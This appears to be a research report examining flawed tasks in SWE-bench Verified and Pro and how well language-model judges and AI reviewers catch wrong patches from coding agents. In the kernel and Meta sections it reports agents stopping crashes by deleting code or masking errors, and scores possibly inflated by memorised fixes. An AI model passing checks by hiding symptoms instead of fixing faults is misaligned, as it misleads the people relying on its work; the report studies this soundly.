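In the six months to February 2026, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect what a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had revealed much less memorised material.

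### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Each task in SWE-bench Pro comes with a written list of requirements. The benchmark's paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, says that a professional engineer reviewed every task, clarified the description and removed ambiguous tests. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

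- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could read the project's code and run its tests, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that the surrounding code would fill. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the reference patch before they looked at the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

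OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments about the kind of flaw overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This figure doesn't measure agreement on whether a task was broken, and OpenAI gives no kappa for either question.

Both percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, so they avoid the problem with the 59.4%. But they are calculated as if the 445 tasks that the filter let through were all sound, and nobody reports having checked a sample of those tasks.

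Not all the broken tasks reject correct patches, however. OpenAI sorted the flaws into four main categories. Overly strict tests, instructions that leave out a requirement, and misleading instructions can all cause a correct patch to fail. The fourth category, tests that check too little of the requested feature, lets incomplete patches pass. The engineers chose it as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the two reviews' totals are much closer, at about 25% and 23%.

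OpenAI's example of misleading instructions involves a function that writes a table of contents. The instructions specify the spacing and show one space at the start of a line, but the tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

In February, the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had checked 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help. One task tests an operator that should return true if a value is not in a list. The test expects false for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, even though 3 is not in the list. The project's developers had programmed the operator incorrectly and fixed it later, but the benchmark kept the tests for the faulty version.

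### How the benchmarks' creators responded

SWE-bench's creators still defend their benchmark. In June 2026, its website presented the Verified subset as suitable for "reliable evaluation". That month, Press (2026), one of the creators, rejected the argument that public data make the benchmark invalid, pointing out that models scored close to 0% at first. Those scores show that early models had not memorised the answers, but OpenAI's evidence concerns much later models.

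According to Latent Space, the creators also thought that scores could rise to between 87% and 95% before the benchmark stopped being useful. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Vals AI's results for Claude Opus 5 are higher, so models must be passing some of the flawed tasks. They may remember the missing details, guess them or infer them from the project's code. No published test distinguishes between these explanations.

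The makers of SWE-bench Pro went further and repaired the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI audits flagged 200 tasks, coincidentally the same number as OpenAI's, and that 23 engineers checked every flag. After a final review of the whole set, the team had repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but about half of them had faults only in the grading software or its setup. In 156 tasks (21% of the benchmark), the tests required something that the instructions left out or contradicted.

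If the instructions were missing a requirement, the engineers added it rather than changing the tests to fit. A colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch then wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the tests. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so almost all of them are solvable. Wrong patches may still pass, because the engineers added almost no new checks.

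The following table compares how many tasks each audit found with tests or instructions that could make a correct patch fail. It excludes faults in the grading software.

| Audit | Benchmark | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's engineers | Verified | at least 15% |
| Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges | Verified | 23% |
| OpenAI's AI agents and a researcher | Pro | about 23% |
| OpenAI's engineers | Pro | about 25% |
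| Dan and colleagues | Pro | 21% |
| Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges | Pro | 35% |

The 35% is probably too high. Aggarwal and Hu's judges could not see the project's code, which sometimes settles details that the instructions leave open. Aggarwal and Hu also had no SWE-bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure false alarms there.

### Why METR found so few unfair failures

METR's figure of one unfair failure in 27 issues isn't comparable with the table, because METR judged whether the particular patches it had were good, while OpenAI's audits examined whether the tests could reject any correct patch. A task with an over-strict test can still get many patches that are wrong.

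METR also included weaker agents. Its five models failed 44% of their attempts, presumably often because they could not solve the problem. The 30 agents in Aggarwal and Hu's study failed only about a quarter of theirs, and a large share of those failures were on tasks with over-strict tests. About a third of their failed patches (1,331) passed the loosened tests, compared with METR's one issue in 27. As agents improve, unfair tests should account for a growing share of their remaining failures.

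METR's sample was also small. The maintainers rejected a third of the patches their own projects had already merged, so they probably also rejected some agents' patches that behaved correctly.

### When a judge disagrees with the tests

Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, examined how over-strict tests affect a judge's apparent error rate. The company's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes a judge that scores patches against a rubric without running them. On roughly 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the judge scored 152 failing patches higher than the average passing patch. A language model with access to the patch, the reference patch and the test results then classified each of these disagreements.

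In 23% of the cases, the patch was a valid solution with a different design from the developers', so the judge was right and the tests were wrong. About a fifth were mistakes by the judge, such as accepting unfinished code. In the largest group, 47%, the patch had the right fix but failed on something incidental, such as a broken import. Faros AI counts these in the judge's favour because its scores are meant to give partial credit, but they would be errors for a judge that has to decide whether a patch works.

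Over-strict tests therefore account for less than a quarter of this judge's apparent false acceptances, and that estimate relies on another model's labels. Faros AI also tried to use the disagreements to find broken tasks, but the disagreements were spread too evenly across the benchmark to identify any.

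## A language-model judge compared with Google engineers

Tests can wrongly pass or fail a patch, so a judge's error rate is more informative when measured against people's verdicts than against test results. Shi and colleagues, who work at Google, compared a judge with engineers on 115 patches that had each passed a test for the reported bug. The judge accepted about 31% of the patches that the engineers considered invalid. Shi and colleagues also measured how often the engineers agreed with one another, which METR and the LLVM researchers could not do.

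### How often engineers agree

All the bug reports came from sanitizers, tools that check a program for certain kinds of error as it runs. For example, a sanitizer might detect that the program has read a variable before giving it a value. Each report comes with a failing test.

In a first experiment, three of the researchers judged the same 52 passing patches for five bugs. Each read the bug reports and reference patches, wrote a rubric for every bug, and then judged all the patches twice, once with their own rubrics and once with a colleague's. The table gives Cohen's kappa for pairs of verdicts and, for groups of three, Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters.

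| Who judged the patches | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three engineers, each with their own rubrics | 0.31 |
| Two engineers, each with their own rubrics | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| One engineer, first with one set of rubrics and then with another | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two engineers with the same rubrics | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new engineers with shared, improved rubrics | 0.66 |

An engineer who switched rubrics agreed with their own earlier verdicts barely more than with a colleague's, so the choice of rubric seems to have mattered more than the choice of engineer. The three engineers disagreed about the root cause of a bug, whether to tolerate unnecessary changes, and requirements beyond the program's behaviour. Sometimes they disagreed because one of them had misunderstood the code.

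They discussed these disagreements, agreed on a template and wrote a new rubric for each bug. Three new engineers then judged the same patches with these rubrics and reached the kappa of 0.66. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the engineers who wrote the rubrics already knew which points would come up in these 52 patches. In the main study, which had far more bugs, three engineers with shared rubrics were unanimous on 70% of the patches. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.60, still about twice the 0.31 for engineers with separate rubrics.

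An older study found similar agreement among people with no stake in the result. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018), 35 professional developers judged whether 189 patches from earlier repair tools were equivalent in behaviour to the project developers' own fixes, with five developers per patch. All five gave the same answer for 62% of the patches, and the average kappa between two developers was 0.69. But equivalence is a narrower question than whether a patch is valid, because a developer who answers it strictly must reject a patch whose behaviour differs harmlessly from the reference patch.

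### What a rubric contains

The Google template asks for the root cause of the bug, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. The published example concerns a C++ class with a new member, meaning a variable that belongs to the class. Shortened and reworded, it looks like this:

```
Cause: the new member has no starting value,
       and later code reads it.

A valid patch must:
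1. give the member a starting value
2. use the value that means "not set"
3. do this on the line that declares the member
4. change the class itself, not work around it in the test
```

The first two requirements concern the program's behaviour, and the fourth stops an agent from hiding the error. The third requires the agent to set the value on the declaration line, but the error would also disappear if the agent set the value in all of the class's constructors, the functions that run when a program creates an object. Using the declaration line is safer because the value will be set even if someone later adds a constructor that doesn't set it, and a reviewer might insist on it for that reason. An engineer who follows this rubric will therefore reject some patches that work. A valid patch in this study must also pass code review, so some of the invalid patches behave correctly.

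### How the researchers tested the judge

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, both drafted the rubrics and judged the patches:

1. The model receives the bug description and the reference patch, and drafts a rubric that follows the template.
2. An engineer corrects the draft and gives a reason for each change. A second engineer checks the changes.
3. The model receives the bug description, an agent's patch and the corrected rubric. It reasons about the patch, labels it valid or invalid, and justifies the label.

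Engineers do the second step once per bug, and the judge can then apply the rubric to any number of patches. Its input includes only the lines a patch changes and a little surrounding code. It can't run the program or look up other files.

The researchers had Google's own repair agent make 20 attempts at each of 50 bugs. Of the 1,000 attempts, 504 passed the test from the bug report. The researchers sampled up to three different passing patches per bug, which gave 115 patches for 48 bugs. Three of the researchers judged each patch independently, using the corrected rubric and without seeing the language-model judge's verdicts. They discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

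The engineers found 71 of the 115 patches (62%) invalid. That rate is much higher than the 11% Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. A patch had to pass only the sanitizer's test to enter the Google sample, and the engineers could reject it for reasons that Wang and colleagues ignored.

### How often the judge was wrong

Shi and colleagues report precision, recall and some of the underlying counts, but not the false acceptance rate. The counts below and the kappa in the last column are calculated from their figures.

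| | All 115 patches | 81 patches with unanimous engineers | 34 patches on which engineers first disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid patches the judge accepted | 22 of 71 (31%) | 8 of 46 (17%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Valid patches the judge rejected | 3 of 44 (7%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Kappa between judge and consensus | 0.57 | 0.75 | about 0.2 |

The false acceptance rate is based on only 71 invalid patches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 21% to 42%. The interval would be even wider if it accounted for patches for the same bug sharing a rubric.

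The engineers had disagreed about 14 of the 22 patches that the judge wrongly accepted. Shi and colleagues conclude that many of the judge's mistakes are on patches that people also find hard. That is fair, but the judge did badly on those patches. It labelled 19 of the 34 disputed patches correctly, while a judge that rejected all 34 would have labelled 25 correctly. People using the judge in practice also don't know which patches engineers would disagree about, so its 31% false-acceptance rate on all patches is a better guide to its performance than the 17% rate that excludes the disputed ones.

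The average kappa between an individual engineer and the consensus was 0.76, compared with the judge's 0.57 on the same patches, but this comparison favours the engineers because each of them had helped to form the consensus. Each disputed patch initially split the three engineers two to one, so two of the three possible pairs disagreed about it. This means that, before any discussion, two engineers agreed on about 80% of the 115 patches on average. The judge agreed with the consensus on 78%. An outside engineer would probably match a consensus more often than a single colleague's first opinion, so the judge was likely somewhat worse than an extra engineer would have been, though perhaps not by much.

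The judge also accepted invalid patches far more often than it rejected valid ones. Of the 52 patches it rejected, 49 were invalid, but so were 22 of the 63 it accepted. A team that used it as a filter would cut the share of invalid patches from 62% to 35% and lose few valid ones, but would still have to review the patches it accepted.

The judge and the engineers had similar difficulties. Of the judge's 25 errors, 10 came from overlooking a requirement in the rubric, 9 from judging unnecessary changes differently, and 6 from an unclear rubric. Of the engineers' 34 disagreements, 15 came from someone overlooking a requirement, 9 from unnecessary changes, and 8 from unclear rubrics, while only 2 were about whether the code worked.

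### Why a rubric needs correcting

Engineers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics (88%). The median change was 14% of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. The engineers deleted text from 39 rubrics but added text to only 3, so the model's main fault was including too much. In 31 rubrics they removed requirements that a correct fix didn't need, such as extra tests or comments. In 10 they removed details specific to the reference patch, and in 9 they corrected factual errors, including wrong explanations of the bug's cause.

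To find out how much the corrections helped, Shi and colleagues gave the judge three other kinds of guidance: the uncorrected draft, a free-form rubric that the model wrote without the template and nobody corrected, and the reference patch with no rubric. The counts in the last two columns are again calculations, and those below the first row are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

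| What guided the judge | Kappa, all patches | Kappa, unanimous engineers | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Valid patches rejected (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 0.57 | 0.75 | 22 | 3 |
| Draft rubric | 0.38 | 0.52 | 19 | 15 |
| Free-form rubric | 0.29 | 0.33 | 35 | 8 |
| Reference patch only | 0.39 | 0.44 | 29 | 7 |

The corrections reduced the number of valid patches that the judge rejected from about 15 to 3, but the judge accepted about three more invalid patches than it had with the draft rubrics. Shi and colleagues take the rise in precision from 0.60 to 0.65 as evidence that the corrections removed errors that had led the judge to accept invalid patches. But precision rose only because the judge also accepted many more valid ones.

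A draft rubric rejects valid patches because the model writes it from the reference patch and can't easily distinguish the details that matter from those that don't. For example, a rubric drafted from the developers' fix to the `initials` function might include the requirement "calls `split()` without an argument". A patch that handles every kind of space correctly but finds the words in another way would then fail. An engineer would change the requirement to "handles any number of spaces, anywhere in the name", and the patch would pass.

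Correct patches often differ from the developers' own. The survey *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct had different code from the developers' fix, and some of them changed a different part of the program. *Rubricon* (2026) reports a similar problem with a system that writes rubrics for many kinds of task, not just code. When criteria based on an expert's answer were added, they tended to turn the expert's particular choices into requirements.

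Hiding the reference patch from the model doesn't fully solve this. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models write rubrics from the task alone and use them to choose the better of two answers. On coding tasks, one judge running on Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 59% of the time with its own rubrics and 88% with rubrics written by people. Strict but unnecessary rules made up 13.7% of the criteria in the models' rubrics and 8.4% in the human ones.

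Two studies of SWE-bench Verified also kept the reference patch hidden. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored the project's code before it wrote each rubric. For patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric, the researchers had GPT-5 compare the rubric's objections with the tests and the reference patch. It classed 54% of the objections as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were too specific, redundant or at odds with the task. So an uncorrected rubric can expose real faults in passing patches, but a reviewer would have to separate them from nearly as many poor objections. No person checked GPT-5's labels, and GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics.

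In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) went further and told the agent to include only criteria that any correct solution could meet. The agent knew nothing about the reference patch except its length. Even so, 47 of the 500 reference patches scored less than half the available marks on the rubrics for their tasks. Passing patches that resembled the reference scored higher than failing patches for the same task 87% of the time, compared with 76% for passing patches written differently. The study used the benchmark's tests to measure success, so its results can't show whether the rubrics catch wrong patches that pass. They do support the finding that the choice of rubric matters more than who applies it. Scores varied about four times as much when the researchers generated a new rubric for the same task as when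 the judge reused the old one.

### Judging bugs that nobody has fixed yet

The Google rubrics start from the developers' fix, which exists for benchmark bugs but not for new ones. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, tries to do without that fix. The model reads the bug report and the original version of the files that the agent changed, and writes a "fix specification" describing what a correct patch should do. No engineer corrects the specification before a judge uses it to assess the patch.

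On 174 bugs reported by people, this judge accepted 28% of the bad patches, while a judge without a specification accepted 64%. The specification may not explain the whole difference, because the second judge also read the full record of the agent's work, including its reasoning, which could have made a bad patch look more convincing. The 28% can't be compared with the 31% in the main study, because Cambronero and colleagues counted a patch as bad if it failed a hidden test for the bug. Many of these patches therefore had faults that testing would have caught.

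Cambronero and colleagues' results for 50 sanitizer bugs are more relevant, because those patches had already passed the test from the bug report. Without a judge, about half were acceptable. Keeping only the patches in which the judge had most confidence, roughly the top tenth, raised the share to 62% with a specification and 65% without one, so the specification didn't help. The judge hardly helped with the two most common kinds of bug, uninitialised variables and data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordination. The researchers suspect that the test had already removed the obviously bad patches. They add that an agent can stop a data race by making one part of the program wait for another, which looks correct to a judge but may slow the program more than a Google engineer would accept.

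The same two kinds of bug account for 72 of the 115 patches in the main study. Shi and colleagues don't break down their results by kind of bug, so it is unclear whether corrected rubrics removed the difficulty.

### What the comparison leaves open

The engineers and the judge used the same rubrics. If a rubric included the wrong cause or an unnecessary requirement, both would reject a good patch and the study would count that as agreement. The kappa of 0.57 therefore measures how well the judge applies a rubric that engineers have approved, not whether the rubric is right. Nobody judged the 115 patches without a rubric, and the engineers who judged them had not written the original code.

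The engineers' verdicts depended on the corrected rubrics, so a judge given those rubrics had an advantage over one given a draft or the reference patch. Some of the rise in kappa from 0.38 to 0.57 must therefore come from giving the judge the engineers' own criteria. But some probably comes from better rubrics, since most of the edits removed requirements that no reviewer would need.

Shi and colleagues want to reduce disagreement over unnecessary changes with a general rule that any patch containing them is invalid. During the corrections, engineers had deleted requirements such as "changes must be minimal" from the drafts as superfluous. The new rule would probably raise agreement among engineers and between engineers and the judge. But it would also reject patches that fix the bug, so a higher kappa would not mean the judge was better at finding faulty code.

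The researchers also designed the method, corrected the rubrics and judged the patches themselves, although they did so before seeing the judge's verdicts. All the bugs came from Google's own code, and 44 of the 48 were in C++. The study used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so another judge might do better or worse. (Researchers at Meta have since compared a judge with their own developers.) Sanitizer reports are also unusually precise, with a failing test and a named type of error. The vague issues in SWE-bench may be harder to work from, both for a judge and for the engineers who correct its rubrics.

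### What happened when the judge reviewed all 504 patches

Shi and colleagues also ran the judge on all 504 passing patches, and it rejected 219 of them (43.5%). Engineers would probably have rejected more, because the judge tends to accept too many patches. On the 115 patches, it rejected 69% of the invalid ones and 7% of the valid ones. If those rates hold for all 504, a 43.5% rejection rate implies that about 59% are invalid.

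A model sorted the judge's reasons for the 219 rejections into groups:

- 60.6% of the patches broke a specific rule in the rubric, for example about coding style, memory management or where to make the change. Some of these patches may have fixed the bug.
- 26.6% hid the symptom or changed the wrong place without addressing the root cause.
- 7.3% were incomplete.
- 5.5% introduced a new problem.

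The last three groups add up to about 86 patches, or 17% of the 504. That is a better figure to compare with studies that measure only whether the code works, although some of the broken rules may also have involved real faults.

Some of the judge's reasons were plainly mistaken. For 5 patches it mentioned compilation errors, which prevent a program from being built, although all 5 had been built and passed their test. The rubric required a change to one file and a matching entry in a list of dependencies. The patches didn't use that file, so they didn't need the entry. A judge that could build the program would not have made this mistake.

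The agent produced at least one passing patch for 96% of the 50 bugs, and at least one patch that the judge accepted for 80%. The 80% figure may still be too high, because the agent made 20 attempts at each bug and a single false acceptance was enough to count the bug as fixed.

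## Judges compared with developers at Meta, on Linux kernel crashes and on design rules

Unlike Google's judge, which had a corrected rubric for every bug, a judge at Meta had only the patch and some examples. It accepted 61% of the patches that Meta's engineers considered unacceptable. In studies of Linux kernel crashes and of projects' design rules, the judges had more to check a patch against and agreed much more closely with people, but they also had different questions to answer.

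### Meta's filter for poor patches

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs failing tests in Meta's code. Once a patch makes the test pass, a judge decides whether to discard it or send it on towards human review.

The judge is a fairly small model from Meta's Llama family. Its prompt contains ten acceptable and ten unacceptable patches as examples, and its only other input is the new patch. A patch is "acceptable" if an engineer would probably approve it, so a working patch can be unacceptable because it uses an outdated library or an unwelcome style.

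Meta's engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches, presumably all ones that had passed their tests. They found 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones, and the other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 46 | 115 | 161 |
| Judge rejects | 11 | 72 | 83 |
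| Total | 57 | 187 | 244 |

The judge accepted 61% of the patches that the engineers rejected (false acceptances) and rejected 19% of those they accepted (false rejections). It agreed with the engineers on 48% of the patches overall, with a kappa of about 0.12. The published precision and recall match these figures only if the study's table swaps the labels of its two classes.

Maddila and colleagues wanted the judge to be right when it discarded a patch, and 87% of the patches it discarded were unacceptable. But 77% of all the patches were unacceptable, so discarding patches at random would have been right nearly as often. They said they wanted a judge to avoid wasting engineers' time and losing their trust. Those goals depend more on how many unacceptable patches the judge catches, and it caught only 39%. Five out of seven patches it accepted were unacceptable.

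The filter may still be worthwhile if patches are easy to generate and reviewers are busy, because it removes between six and seven poor patches for every good one it loses. It could perform worse on new patches than it does in the table, because Meta used these 244 patches to calibrate the judge, according to one passage in the study.

Between February and April 2025, the agent submitted 1,589 patches that had passed the judge and Meta's other automatic checks. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405 (31.5%). This is close to the share of accepted patches in the table that were good, 29%. Maddila and colleagues attribute the merge rate partly to the judge, but they did not test the system without it. Unmerged patches weren't always bad. In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 were mainly about tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed at random.

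One comment shows what a judge can miss if it sees only the patch. The agent had disabled a check in a test, and an engineer at first thought this was foolish, but then noticed that an earlier change, made during an emergency, had disabled the function call that the test was checking. The agent's patch was right, but it looks like cheating to a judge that hasn't seen the earlier change.

### Linux kernel crashes

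A program called Syzkaller looks for bugs in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by running huge numbers of generated inputs. Most of its crash reports come with a reproducer like those in the LLVM study. *CRASHFIXER* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as successful if the reproducer no longer crashes the patched kernel. This is a weak test, because a patch can stop the crash by removing something the kernel needs.

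The researchers compared 79 successful patches, each for a different bug, with the kernel developers' own fixes. They judged 26 equivalent to the developers' fix and 12 "helpful", meaning the patch addressed the right cause but differed in some details. The other 41 stopped the crash by changing or removing existing functionality.

Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, wanted to make the same comparison for a new benchmark of 534 kernel bugs, too many to do by hand. Their judge receives the agent's patch, the developers' fix and the developers' message explaining it. It accepts a patch only if its structure and logic match those of the developers' fix, apart from variable names. Gemini 3 Flash votes nine times on each patch, and the majority decides.

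The researchers tested the judge on the 79 patches from the earlier study:

| | Equivalent | Not equivalent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 51 | 56 |
| Total | 25 | 54 | 79 |

One patch seems to have changed category since the earlier study, which counted 26 equivalent patches. The judge agreed with the manual comparison on 90% of the patches (kappa of about 0.76). It accepted 6% of the non-equivalent patches and rejected 20% of the equivalent ones. With so few patches, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 2% to 15% for false acceptances and 9% to 39% for false rejections.

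The result probably overstates slightly how well the judge performs, because Huang and colleagues tried four models on these patches and chose the best, which beat the others by only two or three patches. The labels also came from researchers, not kernel maintainers, and the same two people led both studies.

The judge's rule seems stricter than the one people applied, which may explain why it rejected equivalent patches more often than it accepted others. Mathai and colleagues describe a crash in the driver for Wacom drawing tablets. If a device reports a packet length of zero, the kernel fails while calculating how much memory to set aside. Slightly simplified, the two fixes are:

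```c
/* Developers, in wacom_parse_and_register */
if (!features->pktlen)
    return -ENODEV;

/* Agent, in wacom_devm_kfifo_alloc */
if (features.pktlen == 0)
    return -EINVAL;
```

Both stop with an error before the faulty calculation. The researchers put the agent's patch in the same category as equivalent ones, although it changes a different function and returns a different error code. A judge that insists on the same structure would probably reject it. (This bug was not one of the 79.)

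### How patches stop a crash without repairing the kernel

Huang and colleagues describe several ways a patch can stop the crash but differ from the developers' fix. In an "amputation", the patch skips the code that would have failed. The agent in the earlier study once did this by deleting the call that raised a warning, while the developers added proper handling for the case that triggered it. Other patches hide an error by replacing a bad value with a valid one. In the Wacom driver, that would mean changing the zero length to one and continuing as if the device had reported it. A patch can also prevent the crash but leave related data or error handling inconsistent.

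The "helpful" patches are closer to being right. In one case, the kernel mishandled a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) whose recorded size was negative. The developers' fix sent such links through the kernel's general code for links. The agent's patch also checked for a negative size, but it returned an error and added a second check that the developers had not considered necessary.

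Huang and colleagues use "partial fix" differently, to mean a patch that fails the test because the reproducer now causes a different crash in the same component.

On the 534 newer bugs, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes, and the judge found its patch equivalent to the developers' for 20% of the bugs. About 27% of the passing patches matched the developers' fix. Huang and colleagues treat the two percentages as upper and lower limits on the share of bugs with a valid patch, since a patch that differs from the developers' can also be right. The range is too wide to estimate how many passing patches are wrong.

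In a separate experiment, when an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro could test its patches as it worked, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 58% to 75%. The share of bugs with an equivalent patch hardly changed, from 15.0% to 15.3%. Some of the additional patches may be valid alternatives, but Huang and colleagues conclude that at least part of the increase comes from hiding the symptom.

Judging patches by whether they are equivalent to the developers' fix can also reward a model for remembering that fix. Gemini 3 Pro matched the developers' fix for 16.7% of the bugs fixed before its training cutoff and 13.6% of those fixed later.

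### SWE-Shield and the projects' design rules

SWE-Shield, a benchmark from 2026, measures whether patches follow rules that a project's developers have expressed in code reviews. Language models extracted the rules from old review discussions and linked them to issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Two annotators checked all 2,458 links, with a kappa of 0.78, and the benchmark includes 1,787 of them, covering 495 issues.

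One design rule requires a Django function that locks files to catch only the error that means the file is already locked. An agent's patch caught a much broader range of errors, so it could also hide unrelated failures. Breaking a design rule can therefore change what a program does, although other rules concern only how easy the code is to maintain.

Three language models read the issue, a rule and the patch, then vote on whether the patch satisfies the rule, violates it or is neutral, meaning the rule does not apply. A patch is fully satisfactory if at least one rule applies and the patch satisfies every rule that applies.

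The published percentages imply that three agents produced 534 test-passing patches for the SWE-bench Verified issues, and that 218 of them (41%) were fully satisfactory. The benchmark's results list the other 59% as violations, but the columns add up only if that group also includes patches with neutral verdicts. The overall totals show that between 28% and 53% of the passing patches broke a rule. If neutral verdicts were about as common among passing patches as among failing ones, a little under 40% broke a rule. For SWE-bench Pro, 123 of 265 passing patches (46%) were fully satisfactory.

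The paper also reports almost no relationship between passing the tests and following the design rules. Its statistics can be reproduced only by counting neutral patches as violations, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper also notes that some reference patches break the rules but doesn't give a rate. Without that baseline for human code, the results can't be adjusted the way METR adjusted its own.

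### Why the kappa of 0.79 can't be right

To check the judges, two experts with more than five years of development experience assessed the verdicts on 318 patches. The reported agreement is 80.8%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7934. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that these two numbers imply:

Pₑ = (Pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.808 − 0.7934) / (1 − 0.7934) ≈ 0.07

Two raters choosing among about fourteen equally common labels would agree by chance 7% of the time. With a yes/no label, 80.8% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.63. SWE-Shield has three labels, which raises the limit to about 0.72.

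The two numbers must therefore measure different things, or one of them is a mistake. The kappa might describe agreement between the two experts, or it might cover individual rules while the 80.8% covers whole patches. It could also be a weighted kappa, which counts some disagreements as less serious than others. If every disagreement involved "neutral" and counted as half an error, the weighted kappa would be about 0.80. Because the kappa calculation is unexplained, the 80.8% is the safer number to use.

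Even that figure may be too high, because the experts apparently assessed the judges' verdicts instead of first writing their own. The creators do not report whether the judges were more often too strict or too lenient. The experts disagreed with the judges on about 61 of the 318 patches, and if all of those were false alarms, a violation rate of 39% would fall to about 20%.

The paper also reports that at least two of the three models agreed in 95% of cases, but three voters choosing among these labels at random would produce a majority about 80% of the time.

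### Different labels, different error rates

| | Meta | Linux kernel | SWE-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Would an engineer accept the patch? | Does it match the developers' fix? | Does it follow the project's rules? |
| Judge's input besides the patch | 20 example patches | The developers' fix and message | The issue and a rule |
| Who labelled the patches | Meta's engineers | The researchers | Two experienced developers |
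| Patches | 244 | 79 | 318 |
| Agreement | 48% | 90% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.72 at most |
| False acceptance rate | 61% | 6% | Not reported |
| False rejection rate | 19% | 20% | Not reported |

All of these judges read code without running it, and agreement was much higher when they had a fix or a specific rule to check the patch against. The extra information may not be the only reason, because the kernel judge also used a newer model and nine votes, and comparing two patches is easier than predicting whether an engineer will approve one.

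None of the labels exactly matches whether a patch is wrong. Meta's engineers could reject working code for its style, a kernel patch can be correct without resembling the developers' fix, and a patch that breaks a design rule may still resolve the issue. The kernel judge's false acceptance rate of 6% therefore applies to patches that differ from a known fix. It doesn't show how many wrong patches the judge would accept if nobody had fixed the bug yet.

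## Claude reviewers and 90 patches that had passed the tests

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026), Zax Shen, Hanling Zhang and Zixu Wang tested AI reviewers that could run programs, unlike the judges at Google and Meta and in the kernel and SWE-Shield studies. Three Claude models reviewed 90 patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as solved. The best model accepted 45% of the patches labelled wrong, although many of those labels are open to dispute.

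Shen and Zhang belong to Trust My Bot, which develops a free harness for agents, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Wang is independent. According to trustmybot's *TMB Plugin*, the harness stops code from reaching a project's protected branch until a reviewing agent approves it. Shen and Zhang therefore have an interest in showing that such reviews work, but it probably didn't shape the main result, because they conclude that none of the settings they tested makes a strong gate.

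### Where the labels came from

The 90 patches are agents' attempts at 68 Django issues, and all of them passed the original tests. The labels came from the strengthened tests of *SWE-ABS*. The 60 patches that failed those tests counted as wrong, and the 30 that passed counted as correct. Shen and colleagues used only issues where the strengthened tests had rejected at least one patch.

After the reviews, the researchers re-checked all 90 labels against seven written rules. Language models applied the rules, each researcher checked a third of the patches, and Shen made the final decisions. Eight patches changed from wrong to correct. In seven of these, the failing test required a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test was broken. Three patches changed from correct to wrong because they didn't handle some input that the reference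 patch handled and no test covered. The final count was 55 wrong and 35 correct.

Changing labels after the verdicts are known can bias them towards the reviewers. The researchers reduced this risk by setting the rules first and checking every label, not only those that a reviewer had disputed. The reviewers' overall accuracy still rose at every setting tested. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 55% of the wrong patches under the original labels and 47% under the revised ones. The rise could come from correcting real errors in the labels or from bias.

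### What the reviewers could do

Each reviewer worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It received the issue text and the Django repository with the patch applied, and it could read files, run commands and write its own tests. It had no internet access and could not see the reference patch or either set of grading tests. Under its prompt, it could reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, though it could comment on untidy code.

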